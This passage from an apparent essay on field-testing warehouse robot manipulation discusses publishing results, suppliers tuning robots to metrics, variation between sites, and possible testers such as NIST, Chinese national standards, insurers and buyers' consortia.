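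Companies may be unwilling to publish what the test finds. Ando points out that field logs can contain personal data, customers' processes, facility maps and embarrassing failures. But a company could publish defects and interventions per 1,000 attempts, and output relative to a person's, without revealing volumes or customers. Companies might still publish only their good results. If they announced each trial beforehand, much as ManipulationNet registers each attempt when it starts, outsiders would at least notice the trials with no results.

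Suppliers will tune their robots to any new test. At a single site this is mostly harmless, because the buyer wants a robot tuned to the station's real orders, and the 2,000 withheld products limit how much memorising can help. Tuning to a single figure is more dangerous. A supplier judged on success rate can make the robot decline difficult items, and one judged on units per hour can let it drop more items, as the calculations for Amazon's stowing robot showed. The warehouse therefore has to report output, defects, declined requests and human help together, and decide in advance how much each is worth.

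The most serious objection is that the results may not hold at the next site. Suppose a robot succeeds in 97%, 95% and 78% of its picks at three warehouses. The average of 90% describes none of them. A rough 95% range for a fourth warehouse comes from

$$\bar{S} \pm t\, \sigma_{\text{site}} \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of sites, $\sigma_{\text{site}}$ the standard deviation between them, and $t$ a factor that shrinks as $k$ grows. With these three sites, the range runs from 38% to 100%, which is no forecast at all. Ten sites with the same spread would narrow it to between 65% and 100%. More picks at the same three sites would hardly change it.

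A supplier should publish the results for each site separately. A buyer should treat results from other sites as a reason to try the robot, not as a prediction, and then run its own test. The defect check takes only one shift, and the warehouse can repeat it after each software update. Ando's proposal has separate stages for testing when the robot moves to a new site and when the model is updated.

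### Who could run the tests

Public bodies have begun to write tests for robot manipulation, but much work remains. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* notes that the field has a growing collection of safety standards but relatively few for manipulation performance. Even for simple parts such as grippers, leading suppliers publish figures like gripping force and repeat accuracy without referring to any standard or test method, according to the US National Academies.

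NIST is the most active body in the United States. It writes that there is a large gap between academic work on AI for robots and what manufacturers can feasibly use, and one of its projects is developing test methods for AI-controlled robots in manufacturing. In April 2026, NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposed a common set of movement and handling tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather, of the standards organisation ASTM International, who calls NIST's proposal the first standardized performance benchmark for humanoids since the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015.

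NIST plans to give US manufacturers free test equipment, and they can test their robots themselves or have NIST do it. In return for their data, NIST will protect their intellectual property, and it will combine the results to show the state of the art. This should persuade more companies to take part, but the combined results won't help a buyer choose between two robots.

NIST's tests for drones used by emergency services are a better model for buyers. Saidi (2026), in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, explains that everyone runs the same tests but each organisation sets its own pass mark to suit its missions. A warehouse and a car plant could likewise share a test and set different pass marks.

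China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, include minimum success rates. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85%. One of the standards covers a simulated test platform, so that different companies face the same scenes and rules. E Lei, of the Beijing innovation centre that led the drafting of one part, says these rates are minimums, not upper limits.

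According to the article, logistics companies count items sorted per hour in different ways, so their figures can't be compared. The standards provide comparable tests of walking speed, grasping and lifting, but a robot could pass all of them and still be too slow or need too much help. At 540 attempts an hour, a 90% success rate means 54 failures an hour, and the standard as the article describes it doesn't separate empty grips from broken goods. More detailed standards may follow. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry proposed in August to develop at least 100 standards by 2028, including methods for grading capabilities and requirements for robots in industrial settings.

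Shared test sites are another possibility. *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Abu Dhabi, where outside researchers can submit software to run on shared robots. It has areas for household work, marine and outdoor work, and inspecting energy infrastructure, but none for warehouse or factory work.

Insurers would have reason to ask for field results because they pay when a robot damages goods or injures someone, and Ando lists them among the people who need this evidence. They could require a logged trial before insuring a robot, and they would see results from many sites. However, they would care much more about damage and injuries than about units per hour.

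A buyers' consortium would have the broadest interest. The ARM Institute, a US manufacturing robotics consortium, already has a working group on metrics and evaluation. According to *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025), the group's leader also chairs ASTM's committee F45, and NIST is developing grasping and assembly standards in one of F45's subgroups. So a test the members agreed on could become a standard fairly quickly. Large buyers such as GXO can set up their own trials, but Saidi reports that 74% of US manufacturers have fewer than 20 employees, and few of those could spare a station for ten days. If 20 of them each ran a robot for one or two shifts under the same rules and pooled the logs, they would also learn how much its performance varies between sites, which no buyer can find out alone.
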